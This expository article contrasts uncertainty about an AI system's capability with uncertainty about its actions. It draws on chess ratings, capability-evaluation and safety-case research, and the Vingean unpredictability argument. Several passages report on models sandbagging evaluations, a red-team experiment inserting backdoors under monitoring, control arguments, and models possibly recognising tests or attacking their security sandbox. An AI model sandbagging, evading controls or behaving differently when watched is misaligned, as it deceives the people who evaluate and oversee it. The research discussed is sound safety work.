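# Uncertainty about an AI system's capability and uncertainty about its actions

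## Not knowing how strong a system is, and not knowing what it will do

People who build, test or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems can be uncertain about them in two ways. Capability uncertainty means not knowing how strong a system is at some kind of task. Action uncertainty means not knowing which actions the system will take, and it can remain even when the system's strength has been measured perfectly. The difference matters for safety because evidence that reduces one kind of uncertainty may not reduce the other, and because researchers disagree about which is more dangerous.

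### A game against a stranger

Chess puts numbers on the difference. Suppose a club player with a rating of 1500 sits down opposite a stranger. Chess ratings come from a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised: players gain points when they do better than expected and lose points when they do worse, and the gap between two ratings yields a forecast of the result. The forecast is an expected score, in which a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

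E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

The 400 in the Elo formula is a convention. The course notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) explain that American chess organisers already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, and that using twice that number in the formula gives the stronger of two players one class apart about a 75% chance of winning. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the statistics magazine CHANCE, a 400-point lead makes the stronger player ten times as likely to win as the weaker one.

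Now suppose the club player thinks the stranger is equally likely to be another 1500 or a world-class grandmaster rated 2700. Against a 1500, the exponent is zero and E = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Against a 2700, the gap is 1200 points, the exponent is 3, and E = 1/(1 + 1000), or about 0.001. The player's expected score before the game is the average of the two, about 0.25.

(It would be a mistake to average the ratings first. The midpoint is 2100, and the formula then gives about 0.03, roughly an eighth of the right answer. The player has to carry both possibilities through the calculation, because a single best guess at the stranger's strength gives the wrong forecast.)

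Then a friend says that the opponent is the grandmaster. The expected score drops from 0.25 to 0.001. Since a draw counts as half a point, the chance of avoiding defeat is now at most 0.002, so a loss is almost certain.

The third decimal place may not be accurate. According to *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation (FIDE), results in 53,305 tournaments between 2010 and 2014 did not follow FIDE's rating tables. Weaker players scored better than their ratings implied, and in March 2024 FIDE compressed its ratings so that the tables would match results again. But the example would work just as well if the true figure were 0.01.

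The club player still can't tell from the whisper what the stranger will play next. They can only pick the best move they can find and guess that the stranger will play it, as they would have against a 1500. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, makes this point about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster whom he calls Mr. G. An observer too weak to tell the two apart would predict the same move for both in any given position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player would change only the odds the observer gives on who wins. Arguably the club player has even lost a little by learning the truth, since their own idea of a good move was a fair guide to what an equal would do.

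Different evidence, such as a file of the stranger's old games, might have helped the club player predict the moves. If the stranger always met the advance of the king's pawn with the Sicilian Defence, the club player could forecast the opening with some confidence. But the club player would learn very little about the stranger's strength, because a beginner can memorise the Sicilian too.

### Four cases

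The two uncertainties can therefore occur together, separately or not at all, and each combination has a counterpart among AI systems.

| | Actions foreseeable | Actions not foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength known** | A spam filter with a measured error rate, sorting the sort of mail on which its makers tested it | A chess engine that beats every human: the win is nearly certain, the moves are anyone's guess |
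| **Strength unknown** | A chatbot that dependably declines questions about making pathogens: the refusal is easy to forecast, but nobody has established what it could supply without it | A newly trained general-purpose model with internet access and an open-ended task, before anyone has tested it |

These are matters of degree, and a real system will sit in different cells for different tasks. The chatbot is the case people most easily overlook. Its makers may feel they know it well because its behaviour is regular, but that regularity hides how capable it is. Testing the chatbot's knowledge of biology would move it up a row, but even thorough capability tests would not move the untested general-purpose model across a column.

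### What counts as a capability

In ordinary speech, a capability is whatever a system can do, but "can" is vague. Some evaluators now use a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024). As *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it, a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

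The word "reliably" excludes luck. A program that prints random characters will, on extremely rare occasions, produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics.

"Tried" is harder to define, but it need not imply a mind. A system counts as trying to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output. An evaluator can check this by varying the question. The answer should change when 41 + 27 becomes 42 + 27, but not when "what is" becomes "work out". If a user has told a model to print 68 whatever the question, the model will answer 41 + 27 correctly but fail the check, because repeating the number explains its output better than addition does.

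Because the definition is conditional, a system that fails may lack the capability, or it may have the capability but not have tried, or have tried under poor conditions. Carro and colleagues therefore distinguish competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. For example, a grandmaster who throws a game for money performs badly but is still as strong a player as before.

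In a capability evaluation, evaluators try to establish, or put an upper limit on, what a system can do, but they can observe only how it performs. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Those results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing power and further training that evaluators use to draw out the system's best performance. Carro and colleagues warn that seemingly minor details of the set-up can change the results significantly. They want evaluators to report how they accessed the model (through a raw programming interface or a finished assistant, for instance), which settings and tools they gave it, and how much text or computing they allowed it to use. Even the same model can score differently from one run to the next when the random seed changes. Each score reflects both the model and its set-up, so two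 different scores for the same model may both be accurate.

It is easier to show that a system has a capability than to show that it lacks one. If a system repeatedly writes working attack code in tests, it can write attack code, provided the evaluators have ruled out that it was repeating answers from its training data. If it repeatedly fails, they have learned only that it fails with those prompts, those tools and that budget. To conclude that it cannot write attack code, they also need to argue that their elicitation was good enough to bring out the capability if it existed.

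Three things in particular make it hard to know how strong an AI system is. Elicitation may be incomplete, so testers don't see the system's best performance. The system may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. And some abilities are emergent, which means they appear in larger or later models without anyone having predicted them from smaller or earlier ones.

### Propensity

Action uncertainty calls for a different measurement. A system's propensity is how likely it is to act in a given way in given circumstances, as distinct from whether it could. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put capability and propensity into one mathematical framework. For capability they take over a standard model from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the system's capability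 θ and the difficulty b of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On this curve, the chance of success always rises with capability θ, and the number a sets how sharply it rises as capability overtakes difficulty b. Replacing θ with a player's rating, b with the opponent's rating, and a with ln(10)/400 gives Elo's formula again.

Propensities do not work like that, since too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is the best. A system with a strong dislike of risk takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Neither mistake need have anything to do with an inability to multiply. The researchers therefore replace the rising curve with a hill, which they build by multiplying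 a rising logistic curve by a falling one:

P(success) ∝ 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − lower limit))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(upper limit − θ)))

θ is the propensity, and success is likely only when θ lies between the two limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1, leaving the capability curve as a special case.

They tried this on six families of language models, after pushing the models towards one extreme or the other on four traits: a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, introversion, and willingness to talk about subjects the model knows nothing about. Estimates of a propensity from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks outside that set. Capability and propensity together also predicted success better than either did alone, which is decent evidence that the two are separate quantities in existing models and that both are worth measuring. The results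 are weaker evidence about danger, because the traits are mild and the researchers deliberately made their propensity questions easy so that lack of ability would not affect the answers. It is much harder to say whether anyone could measure a propensity to deceive in the same way.

Each measurement can also distort the other. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with high communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which would be less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A tester who saw only the low score might conclude that the system lacked skill. If further training or even just a different prompt later changed the tendency, the system would show the persuasive skill it already had.

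A person can also know how often a system does something without knowing when it will do it. If a coding agent wrongly deletes files in 1 run out of 100, someone who knows that rate can expect deletions in about ten of a thousand runs but can't tell which ones. So a person may be uncertain about an action because they don't know the rate, or because they know it but can't predict what will happen in a particular run. Observing more runs improves the estimate of the rate, but predicting a single run's outcome requires knowing something about what sets the bad runs apart.

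### Where chess is cleaner than AI

The game against the stranger makes the AI case look simpler than it is. A chess rating is a single number, earned over many games in which players usually had every reason to do their best. It has meaning only within the pool of players who earned their ratings against one another, which is why the ratings of chess engines are not directly comparable with those of people. An AI system may be excellent at one kind of task and poor at a closely related one, and a new system has no track record. Chess also has a list of legal moves in every position, while no such list exists for a system that can browse the internet and run its own programs. Finally, the stranger's aim is known. Yudkowsky attributes the predictability of Kasparov's win to the observer knowing what Kasparov is trying to bring about on the board and being confident that he is strong enough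 to do it. If the observer didn't know the aim, learning that an opponent was very strong would make it likelier that the opponent gets whatever it is after, but the observer couldn't say what that is. The club player could predict the result, though not the moves, after learning the stranger's rating, but someone who learns the strength of an AI system with unclear aims may be unable to predict even the result.

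Researchers draw three different conclusions from this. Some argue that capability should be measured first, because a system too weak to cause some harm will not cause it whatever it tries. Others argue that even when a system's strength is known, nobody can predict the particular actions of an agent smarter than themselves, so any confidence about the outcome has to come from knowing its aims. They call this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A third group argues that a system's propensities are regular enough for observers to estimate usable odds on what it will do next from its behaviour in many earlier situations.

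## The view that measuring capability bounds the risk

The main reason for measuring capability first is that if a system cannot cause a particular harm, nobody needs to predict whether it will try. If a developer can show that a model could not break into a hospital's network, whoever was using it and however hard it tried, the developer does not also need a theory of the model's goals.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an inability argument and present it as one way to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. For the inability argument to hold, the system must be too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including one where somebody has published its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and removed every restriction on its use.

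To support the claim, a red team (testers who act as attackers) lists the ways users or the system itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the attacks, chosen so that a system unable to do them couldn't carry out any attack on the list. The developer has to show that the model fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them, and that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it. The developer also has to show that the model won't acquire the ability later, while in use, and that the red team is about as good at thinking up attacks as the people and systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues expect that last point to be difficult, since any red team will miss some attacks.

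### How a test becomes a bound

A safety argument needs an upper limit on how badly things could go, but an ordinary benchmark score only shows how well a model did on one occasion. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper limit on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The paper divides the evaluation into four steps and illustrates them with an experiment on backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an intruder into a program later.

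1. Choose a risk measure. The researchers used one proportional to the number of backdoors that a model inserts into a developer's code over a whole deployment.
2. Build a proxy task. They wrote software problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while monitoring and other controls are running.
3. Elicit. A red team prompted the model to carry out the most promising attacks.
4. Extrapolate. They used statistics and game theory to make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how many backdoors the model might insert in real use.

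Evaluators can use proxy tasks to test for abilities that would be unsafe to test directly. Clymer and colleagues suggest asking a model basic questions about bioweapon development and checking whether it gets more than half of them right. To test whether a model could support itself financially on the internet and copy itself, they suggest checking whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A model that can't open the account can't run an online business, so failure on an easy task is more reassuring than failure on a hard one. Evaluators of a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, used the same approach. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a test in which the firm Sequitur Research had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

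In elicitation, evaluators cannot test the terrorist who might use the model, or the model as it might behave at its worst, so they replace each with a "bounding adversary" that is at least as dangerous. They replace the terrorist with a red team. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try and would each be more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The evaluators replace the model with a version trained or prompted to do the dangerous task as well as it can.

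SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a substitution of this kind. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested several variants of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. This variant scored 69.8% on a task that involved getting past the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA, compared with 72.8% for the equivalent variant of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The public would never get to use the unprotected variant, but its score is a better guide to what the model could help someone do if they defeated its safeguards.

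### Why capability is easier to test than behaviour

Evaluators can set a model the same task hundreds of times and count the successes. They can usually check each success, for instance by seeing whether a program runs, and they don't have to predict how the model will do the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company's experts tested GPT-6 Astra against a hardened web browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a web page. The testers could not have predicted which flaws it would use, but they only had to confirm that its commands ran on a machine that should have been out of reach.

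SecureBio's tests suggest another advantage of measuring capability, which is that it can be steadier than behavior. With the separate filtering software switched off, earlier models had refused every request on the DNA-screening task, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that again refused every request. Meanwhile, the score without safeguards moved by three percentage points from one model to the next. This is a single task, and the last change in refusals was deliberate. Still, a safety argument that relied on the model's own refusals would have failed for the early variant, while one that relied on its capability would have needed almost no revision.

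### One success and many failures

One verified success proves an ability, unless the model was repeating a memorised answer. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that solutions had leaked into the model's training data. It built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could hardly have memorised.

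Failures are weaker evidence than successes of what a model can do, partly because of luck. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will still fail 100 attempts in a row about 37% of the time. An attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model has a 99% chance of at least one success. More testing corrects for bad luck, but not for failures that share a cause. If the evaluators left out a tool that the model needed, the model will fail the thousandth attempt for the same reason as the first.

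Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose the evaluators think it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it lacks it, and they expect their elicitation to bring the ability out four times in five if it is there. The model fails. The chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6,

or about 17%. With elicitation that works 99 times in 100, the chance falls to 1%. With elicitation that works only one time in five, it is still 44%, and the failed test has told the evaluators very little. The inability argument is therefore about as good as the case for the elicitation, and adding more questions to the test won't rescue it.

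### Thresholds, and the rule of "cannot rule out"

Several AI companies have turned this reasoning into rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability levels called High and Critical for a few kinds of danger. If a model reaches either level, OpenAI has to put stronger safeguards around it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

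A rule of this kind must cover the case where evaluators don't know whether the model has crossed the line. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes such a case. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. Without waiting to find out, it restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring its reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI did not state that it believed Astra met the threshold until 1 September. If it had waited until then to act, it would have developed a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

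The rule makes sense because leaving a dangerous model without tighter controls is much worse than imposing them on a safe one. Suppose imposing the controls loses 1 unit of value, and going without them when the model is dangerous loses 100. If the controls would prevent the larger loss, a developer should impose them as soon as the chance of danger exceeds 1%. The failed test in the example above left a 17% chance, which is far above that threshold.

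OpenAI makes a similar allowance when a model refuses to answer. GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but is allowed to answer more questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that on a test of knowledge about biological risks, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Since the weights are the same, the gap can't reflect a difference in underlying knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, above OpenAI's 80% mark for High capability.

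Each threshold covers one kind of danger, so a model can cross one without crossing another. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated it Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry. In those two fields OpenAI still relies on a claim of inability, since it treats the model as able to give some dangerous help but not the worst kind. SecureBio's results are compatible with that claim but hardly settle it. The model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, where the expert baseline is 21.6%, but that was only about three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which did better on two other biology tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold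 in biology as well. He also suspects the model was sandbagging on some of the biology tests.

### Are the results only lower bounds?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the best-developed criticism in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They accept that a model's success on a test proves it has an ability, but argue that evaluations can never establish an upper limit on its abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Better tools can appear after the test, as when GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of one class of software flaws to 71%. A model that has some of the skills for a dangerous task may also learn the rest from the text in its context while working on it, without any change to its weights.

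One reply is to insist on a margin of safety. Evaluators can test the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, or on its component parts, and see which it can do. If the model can spot a textbook flaw in code it is given but can't do anything harder, it is far from being able to run an attack by itself, and somewhat better tools probably won't change that. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a small and early OpenAI model, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In that case, Barnett and Thiergart's denial looks too strong. They could fairly answer that people's confidence about GPT-2 comes from everything else they know about small language models, not from any test alone. The margin is a good reply for weak models, but it shrinks with every generation. By August, OpenAI could no longer claim such a margin for Astra in cybersecurity.

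Another reply is to keep testing. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, fixed ones and rerunning the evaluations as tools and training methods improve. This works only if the developer has kept the weights secure, since nobody can withdraw a model that others have already copied. It also requires some warning between tests. Developers hope to see a milder precursor of each dangerous ability before the ability itself, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that the two might arrive close together or at the same moment. For a model that could do harm by itself, a test at the end of training may come too late, because the company has already been running the model internally. OpenAI's measures in August partly addressed this worry, since they covered training and internal use of a model that it had not yet released.

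The remaining reply is fine-tuning, which means further training on a narrow task. If a model has an ability but isn't using it, training that penalises failure should bring the ability out. Redwood Research thinks this would often take few examples, because learning to stop holding back is simpler than learning a new skill. But the trainers need examples of success, which people usually write, and a model might do much better with methods that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that learned to imitate the experts would lose any advantage it had gained from checking more often. Barnett and Thiergart argue that if a model could discover a type of security flaw that no human has ever found, nobody could write the training examples that would reveal this ability.

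How much this weakens the inability argument depends on who would be using the ability. For misuse by people, evaluators only need to find the abilities that attackers could find. Barnett and Thiergart agree that this is possible in principle, although they think current evaluations fall short. Evaluators have advantages over an amateur, such as access to versions without safety training, but they may have none over a state's intelligence service, or over anyone once the weights are public. A system acting by itself is a harder case, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator knew how to bring out. The inability argument is therefore strongest when the threat is amateurs who have to use the developer's service, and weakest when it is a very capable system with bad aims of its own.

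### Do published results support the conclusions?

Even when an evaluation is sound, outsiders may not be able to tell. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the published reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman found that the companies usually gave scores and a verdict without explaining how the scores led to the verdict. For example, OpenAI said that its model o3 was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but not yet able to. On three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 equalled or beat human experts. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think the model was still below the threshold, but it did not give them. It also said that its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges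 to be dangerous. One model had solved 70% of the challenges, and OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion.

Anthropic's reports had a related fault. The company said that its model Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet was weaker, but as Stein-Perlman points out, a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

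These are complaints about extrapolation, the last of Redwood Research's four steps, and companies could meet most of them by stating in advance which result would lead to which conclusion. OpenAI has made some progress on this. The contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows which evaluations the company used to assess each threshold by listing them separately from "additional informational assessments". Its pass mark of 80% on the biology test is also a step towards what Stein-Perlman wanted. But neither the labels nor the pass mark explains why that score on that test should correspond to a given amount of real-world danger.

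### When the threshold is behind

Even a perfect inability argument stops working once the system is capable enough. Clymer and colleagues therefore rate such arguments as weak at scaling to very powerful systems. They expect that AI able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities on their list, such as making money and copying itself on the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also concludes that early safety cases will probably rest on inability, and that later ones will have to argue that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities to cause unacceptable harm.

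Several of OpenAI's claims about what its models cannot do have stopped holding within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated that family of models High but not Critical in cybersecurity. By September, because of Astra, OpenAI could no longer say that its models were below Critical. The July card also rated all three models below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed the High threshold in November.

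The capability view can also draw on what Clymer and colleagues call control arguments. In these, a developer accepts that the system would be dangerous without safeguards, but claims that it is too weak to cause harm under measures such as monitoring and restricted access. Testers assume that the system is pursuing its best strategy for causing harm and check whether it could get past those measures. They don't have to predict whether it would actually try, so the argument still depends on capability. Clymer and colleagues think control arguments can remain usable for longer than inability arguments, but they expect them to fail eventually, because a system with superhuman abilities might find ways around the controls that no red team had considered.

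Once a system is able to do harm, a developer needs evidence about what it will do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on capabilities and alignment, and the alignment chapter includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings. In *Path to Astra*, after concluding that the model was Critical, OpenAI considered whether malicious people might use it and whether it might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping. On unauthorised actions, it put Astra in simulations with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Astra never tried to do so, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried in 56% of such tests.

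A similar asymmetry applies here. A single attempted attack would have proved that Astra was willing to make one, but a run of tests with no attempts can't prove that it never will. Barnett and Thiergart make this point about all tests that give a model a chance to misbehave, and add that a sophisticated model might recognise the test and act differently outside it.

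## The view that known strength still leaves the moves unforeseen

Some AI theorists argue that the stronger a system is relative to the people watching it, the less well those people can predict its particular actions.

Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected his attempt at a similar story and told him that nobody else could write it either. A novelist can call a character a genius, but to show the genius solving a problem, the novelist has to find the solution. The novelist does have more time, and can spend a month on something the character thinks of in a second. Vinge later applied the idea to the real future. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a 1993 paper in which he described science-fiction writers running up against "an opaque wall across the future".

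### Why the moves are hidden and the result is not

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, illustrates the argument. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it did. Since you don't play that well, there must be positions in which you can't predict its move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article on an explanatory website about AI safety, states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. By writing a program that played better than they did, even Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves unaided.

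Some partial knowledge of the moves is still possible. Even a weak player can guess that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn two squares than by doing the same with his king's knight's pawn. They can also be nearly certain that he won't allow checkmate on the next move, and somewhat less certain that he won't leave his queen where it can be captured, because a queen sacrifice might have a point they have missed.

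A forecaster can express this ignorance accurately and still make a forecast that isn't useful. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves and the forecaster gives each a probability of 1 in 37, the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given a certain probability happen about that often. But the same forecast would be just as well calibrated for a player who chose moves at random. A forecaster who is a weak player has no way to concentrate the probability on the right moves.

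The result is easier to foresee than the moves that lead to it. *Belief in Intelligence* compares the situation to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict which way the friend will go at any junction, but is confident that they will reach the airport. The passenger can be confident even without knowing where in the city the journey started, as long as they know that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well enough to do it, and knows the roads.

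The rule that predicts the arrival at the airport doesn't help predict the turns on the way there, which makes it different from an ordinary shortcut in prediction. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over every minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes, and the same rule gives its position after 37.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that there was nothing remarkable about this, since the same is true of a thermostat. If it is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat turns the heating on or off as needed to maintain it. The reader is right, and the comparison strengthens the argument by showing that it doesn't depend on anything mysterious.

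### RandomBlue

You can be sure of losing to a strong player even if you can't tell its next move from a random one. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a player called RandomBlue explains how. In each position, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecasts of the two players' next moves are therefore identical in every position, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

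This is partly because your list has to include some bad moves, since you can't be sure they are bad. Suppose that in each position 5% of your probability is on blunders. Over a game of 40 moves, RandomBlue will blunder twice on average, and it has only about a 13% chance (0.95 to the power of 40) of avoiding blunders entirely. RandomBlue even plays worse than you do, because you would choose the best move you could see every time, while RandomBlue chooses it only as often as you expected Deep Blue to.

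The difference is clearest when the opponent surprises you. Suppose Deep Blue could give up its queen, and you think there is a 1% chance that the sacrifice is sound. If it is sound, you think Deep Blue will play it nine times in ten, and if it isn't, only once in 10,000. The probability you write down for the sacrifice is then

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0091,

or just under 1%. Now the sacrifice appears on the board. If you are playing Deep Blue, the chance that it is sound has gone up from 1% to

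0.009 / 0.0091 = 99%,

and you are probably about to lose. If you are playing RandomBlue, the chance is still 1%, because RandomBlue would have drawn the move equally often whether it was sound or not. You take the queen and expect to win. So a surprising move from a strong player is bad news for its opponent, while the same move from a random one is a gift.

RandomBlue chooses moves using your probabilities, but without the reasons behind Deep Blue's moves. You know those reasons exist even when you can't work them out. If you had unlimited time to calculate, you would know whether the sacrifice was sound, and your list would put nearly all its probability on good moves. RandomBlue would then play about as well as Deep Blue, so the gap between the two players measures what you can't calculate.

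### What a better measurement of strength adds

If this is right, a high score on a capability evaluation may be a sign of greater uncertainty about the model's actions. Suppose evaluators find that a new model can break into 90% of a set of test networks, when its predecessor managed 30%. They can be more confident that the new model will get into a network if told to. But if they already understood every method the old model used, the extra successes may well come from methods they hadn't thought of. OpenAI's testers were in this position when Astra broke out of the hardened browser.

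However, greater strength doesn't always make moves harder to foresee. A strong player avoids bad moves, so there are fewer to consider. If there is one obviously good reply, a forecaster should be more confident that a grandmaster will play it than that a beginner will. Learning that a system is strong therefore helps a forecaster predict its moves mainly if the forecaster can identify the good ones. Uncertainty about a system's actions grows as its skill exceeds the forecaster's, but only on problems hard enough for the difference to matter.

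On those problems, the argument counts against any safety measure that depends on listing what a system might do. A red team can prepare for the attacks it has imagined. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes a worse possibility, in which people would not recognise a successful strategy even if they saw it. In his example, a person in the 11th century who wants to cool a house would understand running cold river water over the walls or floor, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. Similarly, someone who reads an AI system's plans before allowing it to act could reject the plans that look harmful but might approve a harmful one whose effect depended on facts they didn't know.

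Anyone who builds a system stronger than themselves therefore has to approve it without knowing exactly what it will do. Arbital extends this to AI systems that design their own successors. The designer has to establish something that holds for all of the successor's actions, for example that it will take an action only after verifying that the action meets some condition, because the designer can't check a list of those actions in advance. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue couldn't check its moves in advance, but they could check that it was searching for winning moves.

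### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

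The argument is weakest where it infers that whoever can make the same decisions must be as smart. A reader of Arbital's article asked whether a person could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper. This would take an absurd amount of time, but no step would require talent for chess. The person would end up with Deep Blue's exact move but would be no better at chess than before. A second computer running the same program would produce the move as fast as the first. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this because it covers only people's ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof has no such qualification, even though AI developers have plenty of machines to use for prediction.

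Running a copy of the system to predict its moves has its own drawbacks. The copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, which is easy on a chessboard but hard for a system dealing with the outside world. It also gives the move without the reason for it, so if the move is the start of a long plan, the person running the copy may have to keep running it to find out where the plan leads. These practical difficulties don't make prediction impossible, and how serious they are depends on the system and on what its developers can simulate.

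The proof also doesn't establish how much is unpredictable. If a person foresaw 999 of a superintelligence's decisions and missed the thousandth, the conclusion would still be true. Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence's specific actions precisely and consistently, and he accepts that statistical forecasts could do better than chance. He suggests as a rule of thumb, without measurements, that the amount of surprise might be roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the system.

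Yampolskiy also cites results from the theory of computation. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will show some given behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to find out what some complex processes will do is to run them. These limits apply to simple programs as well as intelligent ones, so they can't show that intelligence makes a system harder to predict. They also don't rule out forecasts of the general outcome. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described in less detail.

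Yampolskiy concludes from this that a completely safe AI will never be possible, but that doesn't follow from unpredictable moves alone. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't foresee its moves but, as Yudkowsky points out, does know that the program won't knock over the board. To conclude that a system is dangerous, one has to add that some of its unforeseen actions would lead to results that nobody had ruled out.

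Two of the critics Yampolskiy quotes think much can be ruled out even for a superintelligence. Michael Nielsen argues that the laws of physics would still exclude some possibilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly what the world would become. Bostrom's point is the airport argument on a larger scale, and it also depends on knowing the aim.

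### Simple games and unknown aims

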